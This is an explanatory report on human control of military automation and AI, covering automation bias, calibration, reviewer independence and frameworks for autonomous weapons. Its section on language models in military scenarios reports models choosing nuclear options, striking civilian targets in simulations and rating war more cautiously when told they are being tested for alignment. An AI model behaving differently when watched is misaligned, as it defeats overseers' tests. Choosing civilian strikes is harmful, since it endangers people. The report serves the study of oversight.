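More time and more reviewers help only if the reviewers have good information. Situation awareness is the usual term for what a person knows at the moment of decision. Mica Endsley, an engineer who later became chief scientist of the US Air Force, divided it into three levels in 1995. At level 1, a person perceives the relevant facts, such as an aircraft's position and altitude. At level 2, the person understands what those facts mean together, for example that an aircraft climbing out of a civilian airport on an air route is probably an airliner. At level 3, the person anticipates what will happen next, for instance that the aircraft will pass overhead in two minutes.

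Automation can damage each level. When FirstEnergy's alarm program stalled, its operators no longer perceived that their lines were failing. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado saw a symbol on the screen, but the computer had already interpreted the radar data for them, incorrectly. A supervisor has to predict what the machine will do as well as what will happen in the outside world, and in the second Patriot shooting, the tactical director who ordered launchers to "ready" did not anticipate that batteries in automatic mode would fire at once.

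### How the information goes wrong

A database entry can be accurate when written and wrong ten years later, as with the school in Minab, without looking any different. MISO's outdated grid model in 2003 conflicted with live measurements, which showed that something was wrong. A target database gets no such check unless someone orders new images and compares them with the record.

Sensors leave out context. A thermal camera can show a man carrying something long, but not whether he is a fighter or a farmer. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how nine language models handle missing context by deleting parts of the text from 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.84 out of 1 for decision quality with the full text, 0.74 with 40% missing and 0.52 with 60% missing. The models did not generally become more cautious or ask for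 more information. When the text still gave troop numbers but no longer mentioned terrain or nearby civilians, they often just compared the numbers.

Contradictory reports hurt performance more. When 40% of the data points conflicted, Claude's score fell to 0.48, and the models tended to follow one report and ignore the other. A reviewer who received only the recommendation would not learn that the reports had disagreed.

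Confidence scores can mislead too. Scores are well calibrated if, for example, the system is right in about 90% of the cases it rates at 90%. If it is right in only 70% of them, it makes three times as many errors as its score implies. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) notes that modern neural networks are often poorly calibrated.

People can learn to correct for a misleading confidence score if they quickly find out whether the system was right. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people judge whether an AI's answer was correct in each of 50 trials, with its confidence score as the only useful clue. Among those with an overconfident AI, accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten. When the researchers reversed the scores, so that high confidence meant a probable error, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern. All participants received feedback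 immediately after each answer, whereas a targeting analyst may wait months to learn whether a strike hit the right people, or never find out.

A system that is well calibrated in one setting may also be poorly calibrated in another. If a detector trained on desert images is used in a snowy forest, its confidence may stay high while its accuracy falls. In WARBENCH, Claude scored 0.93 on scenarios involving wars between states and 0.75 on "hybrid" conflicts, in which it is often unclear who is fighting. Li and colleagues suspect that the training data contained more about conventional wars. That is plausible, but the hybrid scenarios may also be harder, and there were only 12 of them.

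Finally, a reviewer usually cannot inspect how a large neural network reached its answer, because the network computes it from billions of numbers that mean nothing to a reader individually. A language model can write out its reasons, but *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) cites earlier research in which such explanations left out cues that had changed the answer. A reviewer can therefore find the written argument sound and still not know what produced the recommendation.

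### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good detector can be wrong most of the time when real targets are rare. Suppose it scans 100,000 objects, of which 100 are real targets. It finds 95% of the targets and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. It then flags 95 real targets and 999 other objects, so only 95 of its 1,094 flags, or about 9%, are right. In general,

share of flags that are right = (hit rate × base rate) / (hit rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

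where the base rate is the share of all objects that are real targets. The same detector gives very different results as the base rate changes:

| Real targets among 100,000 objects | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 990 | 49% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 900 | 91% |

In the first row, the detector classifies 98,996 of the 100,000 objects correctly, so its maker could truthfully call it 99% accurate. That row resembles a city with a few hidden launchers, while the last row resembles a test range full of tanks. A reviewer who knows only the test-range results will expect nearly every flag to be right.

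The detector is still useful in the city, because analysts have to look at only about 1% of the objects. But they should start by assuming that any given flag is probably wrong. To make half the flags right, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate by about 90%.

### Errors that the reviewer shares with the machine

A reviewer who sees only the machine's inputs can check whether its output fits them, but output based on wrong inputs may still pass that check.

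Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 40 are mistakes. In 20 cases it misread an accurate file, and in the other 20 it correctly read a file that was out of date. A reviewer who has the same files and catches 90% of the misreadings will find 18, which leaves 22 mistakes. A second reviewer with the same files may find the last two misreadings but will still approve all 20 targets based on outdated files, even if both reviewers get another hour.

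Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026) point out in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* that errors passed along a chain of AI agents are hard to detect. A person at the end of the chain may see several results that agree only because they all stem from the same mistake.

People tend to treat such agreement as confirmation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used cars were overpriced and gave them advice from an AI that had examined photographs and technical data. Half the participants also saw what the AI concluded from the photographs alone and from the data alone. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI's overall advice was right 75% of the time, whether or not these two conclusions agreed.

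Participants who saw the separate verdicts followed the AI more often, but only when the verdicts agreed. Across all the cars the AI got wrong, they overruled it 35.8% of the time, compared with 41.9% for participants who did not see the separate verdicts. Outside an experiment, agreement between a photograph and a technical record is often useful evidence, so it was reasonable to consider it, but the participants had no way to tell how strong that evidence was.

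### Whether explanations and confidence scores help

Recent experiments mostly find that explanations make people agree more with a machine's advice, whether or not the advice is right. In theory, explanations should help a reviewer reject bad advice, because a flawed argument is easier to spot than a wrong conclusion.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the larger tests, in which the US Army Research Laboratory took part. The 320 participants predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether someone's income was above a threshold. Some saw only an AI's prediction, and others also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People who read a neutral explanation followed the AI more often than those who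 saw only a prediction, and further analysis suggested that much of this extra reliance was on wrong predictions.

Mishra and colleagues also tested written explanations, which raised agreement with correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6% but did not measurably change how often people overruled wrong advice. Overall accuracy rose slightly because the AI was usually right. Even so, the best group averaged 66.9%, while a participant who always agreed with the AI would have scored 75%. Always agreeing would have been the better strategy for a used-car buyer, but a person reviewing targets is there to catch the AI's errors, which the explanations did not measurably help people do.

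Explanations can also make people more certain without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered alone, then saw the AI's prediction, then its explanation. The explanation raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 but did not further improve their accuracy, which ended at 48.8%.

Experience with AI affects how often people accept its mistakes. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) looked at cases in which the AI disagreed with a participant's first answer and was wrong. With a text explanation, people who had never used AI switched to the wrong answer in 73.3% of these cases, compared with 36.9% for people who had. With bar charts, the experienced group switched more often, in 59.0% of cases.

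The evidence for displaying the AI's confidence is somewhat better. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer diagnosis, found that users agreed with the AI less and took longer over the diagnosis when it showed low confidence. The paper also cites research in which pilots who saw live confidence updates were less likely to follow a system blindly. Explaining the uncertainty as well may add little. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were less confident in their decisions when the AI was less certain, but an explanation of its uncertainty had no further effect. The benefit of displaying confidence depends on calibration, because a high score on a wrong answer will not prompt an analyst to look again.

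Some designs seem to help people reject wrong advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites experiments in which people relied less on bad advice when the software made them engage with the explanation before deciding. It also cites work in which explanations helped by showing where the AI might fail. For a target, the explanation could note that the newest image is three years old, which gives the reviewer something to check.

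Most participants in these studies were not professionals and had little at stake. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, came closer to the military setting by testing 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile, then received advice and could change their answer. They changed it nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that testing was still under way. The researchers had randomly assigned both these descriptions and whether the advice was right. In real operations, a good test record is a sound reason to trust a system in general, but it cannot show a reviewer which individual recommendations are wrong.

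### Language models in military scenarios

If the software is a language model, the person also needs to know whether its advice is lawful and whether it would give the same advice if asked again. Models do well on questions about the rules themselves. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and US military ethics, and their average scores ranged from about 81% to 95%. In one question, an attack would probably cause 15 civilian casualties, and the correct option restates the rule on proportionality. A model can choose that option without being able to judge whether 15 casualties would be excessive.

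The WARBENCH scenarios required models to apply the law to a situation. Claude Opus 4.6 complied in 92% of the cases where a legal limit applied. Llama-3.2-3B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, complied in 31%, and in 7.5% after the researchers compressed it to use less memory. Li and colleagues attribute most violations to models not noticing that a limit applied. Having models reason before answering raised compliance by 3.8 percentage points on average. Three of the tested models scored the responses, using checklists written by military lawyers. Their scores matched those of human experts on 85% to 93% of a small sample, so small differences between the leading models may not mean much.

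Violations can also emerge over a series of decisions. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) simulated 90 crises with three older models, each of which played six countries for 14 turns. At least one country attacked a purely civilian target in 16.7% of the runs with Gemini 2.5 and 66.7% of those with Llama 3.1. The expected civilian casualties per strike rose as the crises went on. The menu of actions listed strikes on hospitals and refugee camps, so these rates are a poor guide to what a real planning tool would propose.

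Models often give different answers when asked the same question again. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models every question five times, with the options in random order. On questions about escalation, all five answers matched in only 43% of cases. The share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% to 23% depending on the model, and seven of the eight models chose these options most often when advising North Korea. These questions have no agreed right answer, but a commander who receives one recommendation should know that asking again might have produced a different one.

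Details that should be irrelevant can also change the advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) kept a fictional crisis the same and varied only the language of the prompt. Jensen and colleagues report that in this study, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. In the simulated crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the same model behaved in opposite ways under different time conditions, and some nuclear attacks occurred as a deadline approached and defeat seemed certain.

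The models also answer differently when told they are being tested. Chupilkin asked 20 of them to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" to the prompt cut the average from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's rating fell. A reassuring test result may therefore be partly an effect of the testing itself.

These benchmarks used general-purpose models and short written scenarios, so their error rates do not apply to military systems that are trained differently and use live data. The inconsistency is easier to address, because software can run a question several times and show the user how much the answers vary. However, every run uses the same inputs, so matching answers can all repeat an error in them.

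### Human sources and independent checks

Supporters of military AI can reply that commanders have always relied on sources they could not fully check. Informants lie, analysts summarise reports that the commander never reads, and people are often wrong about why they reached a judgment. On the Vincennes, the false altitude report came from a petty officer, not the computer. The West Point cadets changed their answers about as often for a human adviser as for an AI.

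Opacity alone does not disqualify a source. But a commander can question an analyst, and different analysts tend to make different mistakes, while copies of one model are likely to share the same weaknesses. Still, 20 analysts who all read the same old database will also repeat its errors, so whether the sources are independent matters more than whether they are human.

How much a second sensor helps depends on whether its mistakes are independent of the first's. Suppose a second sensor with the same error rates checks all 1,094 flags from the detector that was right 9% of the time. If its mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, it will confirm about 90 real targets and 10 false alarms, so 90% of the confirmed flags are right. However, requiring both to agree means missing about 10 of the 100 targets, where the first alone missed 5. If the second sensor instead uses the same image and makes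 the same mistakes, it confirms all 999 false alarms, and the share of correct flags stays at 9%. Most real pairs of sources fall between these two cases.

To solve the problem, a second source has to collect its information separately, be recent enough, distinguish between the possibilities in question and arrive before the deadline. A radar and a thermal camera collect information separately, but a heated metal decoy may look like a real target on both, and neither can distinguish a fighter from a farmer. The person also has to be willing to believe the second source. FirstEnergy's operators had one in the phone calls from neighbouring utilities, but dismissed it.

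## Why people defer to machines and stop watching them

People with enough time and good information can still approve a machine's mistake, for three reasons. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation and neglect evidence against it. Vigilance, or sustained attention, declines when a person watches for a long time and little happens. Skills fade when a machine does the work that used to keep people in practice.

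Each problem can occur without the others. An alert and experienced analyst may accept a bad recommendation because the software is usually right. An operator who distrusts the software may still miss its failure in the third hour of a quiet night shift. Another operator may spot the failure at once but no longer know how to run the process by hand. Shorter shifts might help the operator on the night shift but would not help the other two.

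Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. People may act on wrong advice, as the Patriot crew did when their computer classified a British Tornado as a missile. They may also fail to act because the machine has raised no alarm, as FirstEnergy's operators in Ohio did.

A hasty approval may reflect an organisation's instruction to trust the system rather than an operator's bias. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that Israeli officers had only seconds to check Lavender's targets were probably wrong. Citing later reporting in The Washington Post, they attribute the way the army used the system to the confidence levels its commanders had accepted. If so, teaching individual officers to be more sceptical would have changed little, because commanders had accepted the error rate as policy.

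### The work that automation leaves to people

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why better automation can make the human's job harder. Writing mainly about industrial plants, she observed that designers who consider the operator unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they cannot work out how to automate. The operator then has two jobs, monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails.

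People are bad at monitoring automated systems. Bainbridge cites research from 1950 showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor the system, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. At FirstEnergy in 2003, the alarm failed and the operators did not notice. Having operators write down readings does not solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

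Taking over from automation requires skills that monitoring does not exercise. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. An operator who has only watched for years may have become inexperienced again. If the process then swings back and forth, the operator cannot easily tell whether the original fault or a clumsy correction is the cause.

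The operator also takes over without a feel for what the process has been doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this feel. An operator who has to act at once has no time to do that, and usually has to act because something unusual has happened. Handling it takes more skill than normal operation, and the operator has less skill to draw on.

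If a plant installed a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, an operator cannot verify each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. That judgment is a weak check on a military target list, because a wrong target can look plausible.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human help, may require the greatest investment in training operators. She also reported a concern that the supervisors of her time were relying on skills they had learned as manual operators, skills that their successors would lack. The same could happen in targeting, where an analyst who starts work with a system like Maven may never have built a target file from raw intelligence.

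Her paper draws on earlier research and examples rather than a new experiment. The half-hour figure comes from tests of visual attention and may not hold exactly in every control room.

### Experiments on following bad advice

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) used a simulated drone mission to test how readily people give up their own judgment, first with 135 people in a laboratory and then with 423 online. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images, each marked with an enemy or civilian symbol and shown for 0.65 seconds. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried.

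After participants answered, a robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that errors could kill children, and the robot had told them it could be wrong.

| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
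| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Almost nobody changed an answer when the robot agreed. Because the robot disagreed in about half the rounds, its worthless advice lowered overall accuracy by roughly 9 percentage points in the laboratory and 12 online. The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-size physical robot was no more persuasive than one on a screen, and people deferred almost as often to a plain machine that displayed its advice as text.

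The participants' main mistake was to believe, without evidence, that the robot was good at the task. On average they were only about 55% confident in their first answers, and nobody told them during the task whether they or the robot had been right. The online group rated the robot's ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. If those ratings had been accurate, changing their answers would have been sensible.

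Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to model how armed forces identify targets. An analyst can look at an image again or ask for another, whereas these participants had only their memory of images shown for a fraction of a second. The percentages therefore do not apply to real targeting, but the experiments suggest that telling people a system is fallible and that lives are at stake will not make them sceptical enough.

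Knowing a little about AI may make people defer to it more. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries the aircraft-identification task that West Point cadets later performed. When an AI or a human analyst advised them, participants changed their answers in 23% of rounds.

With AI advice, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers an estimated 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% for those in the middle and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to beginners knowing enough to be impressed by AI but not enough to recognise its limits. People also changed their answers more often when the task was harder, and less often if they had done well when practising.

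Only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both knowledge questions correctly, so the top of that curve is based on a small group. The researchers also measured how often people changed their answers, not how often they were wrong to do so. Someone who never switches won't be misled by bad advice but won't benefit from good advice either. People who think well of AI may be more easily misled by its guidance, according to a study using real and synthetic faces described in Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making*.

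### Whether cadets and soldiers defer less

The cadets resisted bad advice better than civilians did. Kahn and colleagues compared the 236 cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the correct answer was visible, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. These are percentages of all trials, including those where the advice was good. When the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the civilians 18.2%.

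Military education may explain the difference, but the cadets were also much better at the task. They identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in the practice rounds, compared with 52% for the civilians, who could have scored about 50% by guessing. People who cannot tell the aircraft apart have good reason to take advice. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, though they acknowledge they cannot prove that training caused it. The cadets were also less confident than the civilians that AI is more accurate than humans.

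Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They recommend repeating the experiment with non-commissioned officers and with mid- and late-career officers. These groups have more experience than cadets, but they may also have used a reliable system for years. A 2016 review that the paper cites found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A cadet who receives advice in ten short rounds has no time to develop the kind of trust that comes from long use of a reliable system.

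### Rejecting good advice

People can also trust a machine too little, which is called algorithm aversion. Ahmed and colleagues note that people may reject an otherwise accurate system after seeing it make one obvious mistake. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, so whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them more open to good advice.

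Those two figures are probably too high. The researchers counted any failure to switch when the advice was correct, and they accept that this cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. They also seem to have included rounds in which the AI agreed with someone who was already right. They analysed 516 cadet trials, and the design would have produced only about 524 easy rounds with any AI advice. If they did include those rounds, 44% greatly overstates how often the cadets turned down a correction.

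The paper also gives the Vincennes as an example of algorithm aversion, stating that the crew rejected Aegis's identification of Flight 655 as a civilian airliner. The US Defense Department's investigation supports the weaker claim that the crew overlooked correct altitude data but Aegis had not identified the type of aircraft.

If reviewers reject too much good advice, adding them makes the combined result less accurate. Take software that is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and a reviewer who rejects half of its wrong recommendations and a tenth of its right ones. The reviewer removes 50 errors and adds 90, so accuracy falls from 90% to 86%. If the software is right in only 700 cases, the same reviewer removes 150 errors and adds 70, and accuracy rises from 70% to 78%. In general, a check improves accuracy only if

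share of wrong advice rejected × error rate > share of right advice rejected × (1 − error rate)

If software is right 99% of the time, a reviewer must be more than 99 times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one in order to reject more wrong recommendations than right ones. In Mishra and colleagues' used-car experiment, the AI was right 75% of the time, which lowered the threshold to three times as likely, but participants still didn't meet it.

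This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which they rarely are, so whether a human check is worthwhile depends on more than the software's accuracy. In the first example, the reviewer cuts the number of wrong targets from 100 to 50 but also sends back 90 lawful ones. A commander with time to gather more intelligence on those 90 may accept that result even though accuracy has fallen, but a ship's crew may not accept a similar increase in wrongly rejected missile warnings, because a missed missile can sink the ship.

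A computer's advice can also do harm when the operator doesn't defer to it. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which a system performed worse with computer assistance because the operator still made the decisions and also had to check the computer.

### Taking over when automation fails

The harmful effects of inattention and lost practice appear when automation fails. A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. As automation increased, people generally performed better and had less work while it functioned, but when it failed, they performed worse and were less aware of what the system was doing. This is called the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. It was much stronger when automation helped to choose the action as well as analyse information.

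That result favours leaving the choice of action to a person, but most of the participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the idea with licensed nuclear operators carrying out realistic procedures in a full power plant simulator. More automation increased the operators' situation awareness but did not have the predicted effects on their workload or on how well they dealt with a failure.

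Several researchers behind the meta-analysis objected. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues point out that the automation in this experiment, a computerised system that helped crews carry out test procedures, never failed. The failure was a valve in the plant that did not close. They also argue that the measure of situation awareness recorded whether operators knew which readings were important, not what those readings were. There may have been too few crews to detect an effect, and the operators' own ratings suggested that automation left them less involved.

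The objection about the valve matters most for human control. A tool that works properly should help a crew handle a broken valve, and the experiment is useful evidence that experienced operators can use one without losing track of the plant's condition. But it did not test what they would do if the tool left out a step or gave a wrong instruction, which is the problem an analyst faces when an AI makes a bad recommendation. Wickens and colleagues accept that their meta-analysis lacked studies of professionals in realistic settings, and they regard the question as open.

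Students may be adequate substitutes for operators for some purposes. *Novices as models of expert operators* describes three experiments for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in which students performed simplified control-room tasks. The tasks placed comparable mental demands on the students and expert operators. This supports using students to test whether a new display causes too much work, but people with the same workload may still differ in how readily they believe a machine. The commission also uses controlled experiments with licensed operators and a database of their training exercises.

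Earlier studies of drivers are also inconsistent, according to *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025). Some found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when partial automation was on. Some found that it led to an unsuitable level of mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Drivers also have more to do than a person watching a nearly static screen, so these studies may underestimate the problem in a quiet control room.

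### Countermeasures

When people decide before they see the machine's advice, the advice cannot shape their first impression. Participants in both the drone and the aircraft experiments decided first, but in the drone experiments most still deferred to the robot when it disagreed. Neither study included a group that saw the advice first, so they do not show whether deciding first helped. Recording the first answer does let an organisation see every case in which the person and the machine disagreed, and it could have those cases reviewed more closely. Agreement should also be treated with some caution, because in the drone experiments it raised people's confidence by about 16 percentage points even though the robot was agreeing at random.

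Training on known failures would give people specific reasons for doubt, such as knowing that a detector performs badly in rain. The cadets' results are encouraging but do not isolate the effect of this kind of training, and none of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis included it. A short general introduction to AI might backfire if Horowitz and Kahn are right about beginners. Bainbridge adds that no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so operators also need practice in solving unfamiliar problems. She found it ironic that plants train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence.

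Displays that show what the automation is doing help in some cases. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that such displays had the expected benefits for automation that controls individual components, but not for automation that carries out procedures on its own. AI agents that complete tasks in several steps are more like the second kind, so designers should not assume that displaying each step will keep the user alert.

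The half-hour limit on attention is a reason to rotate people between monitoring and other duties. But if a newcomer needs 15 to 30 minutes to get a feel for the process, the person in charge would rarely have that feel during half-hour shifts. Overlapping the shifts would solve this but require extra staff. For rare events, Bainbridge preferred automatic alarms and, if necessary, "alarms on alarms", which FirstEnergy lacked.

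A second reviewer can catch errors that the first one misses, provided that the two work independently. If each misses 60% of the wrong recommendations and their mistakes are unrelated, only 36% will get past both. But two reviewers will also reject more of the right recommendations than one would. If each rejects 10% of them and either can block a recommendation, together they block 19%.

A second reviewer helps less if they know the first has approved, because a colleague's approval may be as persuasive as the software's, as the West Point cadets' answers suggest. The second reviewer should therefore work from separate evidence and decide before seeing the verdict of either the software or the first reviewer.

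Giving people part of the task can also keep them attentive. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified targets, and either the pilot or the computer made the final decision to release the weapon. Pilots who made that decision responded faster on a separate monitoring task. The study recommends leaving weapon release to the pilot for performance reasons alone. An active role may help less when a reviewer approves hundreds of targets a day, because the reviewer can start pressing "approve" without thinking.

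Regular manual work is the most direct remedy for skill loss. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. A simple simulator is enough to teach how a process behaves, but operators need a realistic one to practise fast reactions. She tested neither suggestion. US nuclear plants must have simulators for operators' licence tests and refresher training, and this regular practice may be one reason why licensed crews coped better in Jamieson and Skraaning's experiment than the lumberjack effect predicts. Targeting analysts could practise by building a few files each week from raw intelligence, without seeing the software's proposals.

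## Proposed conditions for meaningful human control

Time, good information and regular practice help people control a machine. Several groups have tried to turn such advantages into conditions that a weapon and its users must meet. The differences between their proposals are easiest to see in a single case.

Suppose a commander wants to clear a route for aircraft through enemy air defences. A crew launches a loitering munition, a weapon that circles an area while searching for a target. Like Israel's Harpy, it detects radar signals. It compares them with a stored list of military radars and dives on the first match. The commander confines it to a rural area of 20 by 20 kilometres for two hours, after which its single warhead disarms. Images from that morning show two air-defence radars in the area, both far from any houses. An operator can abort the mission over a radio link but receives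 no video.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2021) points out that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the attack. For example, a commander expects a munition to hit one of two known radars but does not know which, and a third could arrive after launch.

### Conditions for the decision to attack

*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) divides Article 36's concept of meaningful human control into four elements. First, the technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. Second, the user needs accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and where it will operate. Third, a person must start the process while that information is still relevant, and a person or another system must be able to intervene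 in time. Fourth, identifiable people must be accountable for the result.

The munition could meet the technical element if tests show that it recognises the listed radars and ignores others, and if the crew can find out why it chose a target. The information element is harder to meet. Article 36 argues that in equally complex surroundings, a larger area and a longer flight always reduce control, because people and objects move and the commander's intention may change.

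A simple calculation shows how fast this can happen. Suppose that changes serious enough to alter the commander's decision, such as a radar moving next to a clinic, happen at random, on average once an hour in every 1,000 square kilometres. The chance that none happens during the flight is

e^(−rate × area × time)

| Area | Flight time | Expected number of changes | Chance of no change |
|---|---|---|---|
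| 400 km² | 2 hours | 0.8 | 45% |
| 400 km² | 30 minutes | 0.2 | 82% |
| 100 km² | 2 hours | 0.2 | 82% |
| 100 km² | 30 minutes | 0.05 | 95% |

The rate is invented, and a real one would be much lower at sea than in a town. But under these assumptions, cutting the area to a quarter helps exactly as much as cutting the time to a quarter.

Article 36 thinks that a weapon operating for a long time may need a way for someone to intervene. The abort link is of little use here because the operator cannot find out that a radar has moved. A second drone watching the area would make the link much more useful.

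Roff and Moyes also want a person at the tactical level, where officers plan individual attacks, to exercise judgment over each attack. A general's approval of the whole air campaign would not count, and a weapon would need a new order before going on from one attack to the next. A munition with one warhead cannot go on to a second attack, but a commander who launched 20 of them over a province might call the operation a single attack. Roff and Moyes accept that the law sets no practical limit on how far apart the targets of one attack may be.

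The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2023) identifies a related uncertainty about what counts as a "specific military objective" when a weapon acts on a programmed description. The two radars in the images should qualify, but it is less clear that "any listed radar that appears in the next two hours" does.

Horowitz and Scharre propose less demanding conditions. Operators must make an informed, conscious decision to use the weapon, and they must know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful. Developers must have designed and tested the weapon for effective control, and operators must be properly trained. Horowitz and Scharre based these conditions on how armed forces already use weapons, so they do not require an abort link. The munition would probably pass if its crew knew which radars it tends to confuse and had good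 reason to expect the area to stay free of civilians. It would probably fail if its developers had tested it only on an empty range with no civil radars nearby.

SIPRI's *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2020 report with the ICRC, proposes three types of control to reduce or compensate for a weapon's unpredictability: limits on the weapon's parameters, limits on the environment, and human supervision. In the example, the radar list and the timer limit the weapon, choosing a rural area limits the environment, and the abort link allows some supervision. Stronger control of one type can partly make up for weaker control of another. If the enemy is likely to jam the link, the commander can cut the flight to 30 minutes, although a time limit cannot correct a list that includes a civil radar by mistake.

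### Conditions for people and machine together

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) bases its conditions on a philosophical theory of responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action if it results from a decision-making process that is their own and responds to reasons. The paper extends this process to include machines.

Their tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. They make this precise with a test from the philosopher Robert Nozick, which requires the system to be right in the actual case and also to be right if the facts were different. Their example is software that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It classified the photographs correctly but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

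To pass this test, the munition must respond to both facts and reasons. It would have to avoid attacking anything other than an air-defence radar, and hold fire if the commander had a strong moral reason to do so. It fails if a radar moves next to a clinic, because it detects only radar signals and would attack anyway. It could still pass in a place where such a situation cannot arise. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly suggest that self-driving cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists could have separate lanes.

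Their tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible. Responsibility can trace back to an earlier decision, as it does for a drunk driver who chose to drink before driving.

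Commanders may find this condition hard to meet, because it requires more than signing a form. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to consider before using such a weapon. His list includes whether the weapon can comply with the law in that place, whether staff could deactivate it at once and whether the enemy could tamper with its software.

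The two conditions also bear on a dispute about when a person must decide to attack. Peter Asaro, among others, holds that the decision must come shortly before each attack. Roorda argues that commanders keep enough control if they follow proper targeting procedures, such as NATO's, before they launch the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that the decision can come well before the attack, but they doubt that current procedures and training are good enough. On their account, a launch decision two hours before the strike can be sufficient.

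Meaningful control in this sense does not make an attack lawful. A commander who sends a munition into a town knowing that it cannot spare civilians is in control of it and is guilty of the result.

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, turn tracking and tracing into four properties for engineers:

- The system has an explicit domain of morally significant situations in which it ought to operate.
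- The people and the AI have compatible representations of the situation.
- A person's responsibility matches that person's ability and authority to control the system.
- Explicit links connect the AI's actions to people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

The idea of a domain comes from the car industry, where engineers specify the roads and conditions in which an automated car may drive itself. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues extend the idea to cover situations in which a system could operate but should not. For the munition, these would include the surroundings of a civil airport, even if its sensor worked perfectly there.

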